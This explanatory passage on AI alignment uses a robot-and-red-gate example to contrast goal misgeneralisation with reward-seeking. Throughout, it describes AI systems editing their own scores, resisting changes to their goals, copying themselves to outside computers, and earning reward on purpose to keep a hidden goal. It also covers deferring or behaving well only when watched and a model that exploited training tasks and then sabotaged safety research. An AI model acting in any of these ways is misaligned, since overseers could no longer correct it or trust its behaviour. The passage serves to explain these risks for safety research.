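Suppose a robot trains in fields that all have a red gate on the far side, and its reward function correctly rewards reaching the far side. This training could produce three robots with identical records.

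| What the robot aims for | In the training fields | In a field with the gate on the near side | If it can edit its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The far side | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| The red gate | Crosses | Stays on the near side | Goes to the gate |
| A high score | Crosses | Crosses | Edits the score |

The second robot's failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The reward for crossing was already right, so a better one would not prevent the failure. The robot needed training fields in which the gate and the far side were in different places. It makes no difference whether an engineer wrote the reward or an algorithm fitted it to a teacher's drives, since both would give all three robots the maximum score.

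Byrnes explains how this can happen in systems that plan ahead. Such a system usually judges a plan by its value function, a learned estimate of future reward, before the reward function scores the result. Training pulls the estimate towards the true reward, but only for situations that have come up. He compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because of values they already have, even though the drug would feel rewarding if they took it. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that stops the drug from feeling good. By analogy, an AI system might resist changes to its own goals. If the system keeps learning, the reward can correct a bad estimate after the system acts, but this is too late for a plan that nobody can undo, such as copying itself to outside computers.

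Researchers disagree about which goals training is likely to produce. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours systems that reason about how to get reward. It suggests that more varied tasks make this more likely, presumably because heading for a red gate works in only some tasks, while working out what earns reward helps in all of them. In the model, enough variety can make such reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. If this carries over to real systems, moving the gate around would fix the second robot's problem but make the third robot's more likely.

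*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking. It argues that related motives are about as plausible as reward-seeking, or more so, and carry different risks. Some researchers also worry that a system with a long-term goal of its own might earn high rewards on purpose so that training would leave the goal unchanged.

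Some experimental evidence suggests that training on a reward can change a model's behavior beyond the task. The Anthropic model that learned to exploit its training tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research.

This also limits the case for assistance games. The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that actually maximises the person's reward and tracks its own uncertainty. A developer who tried to train such a robot by rewarding it for deferring might get one that defers only when someone is watching.

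McKinney and colleagues tested for a bad reward by keeping the reward and training a new policy on it. To test for a wrong goal, a developer has to keep the policy and change its surroundings, for example by moving the gate. This works well for a robot that can't recognise a test, but less well for a system that can, because a system whose goal is a high score has good reason to cross the field properly while someone is checking.
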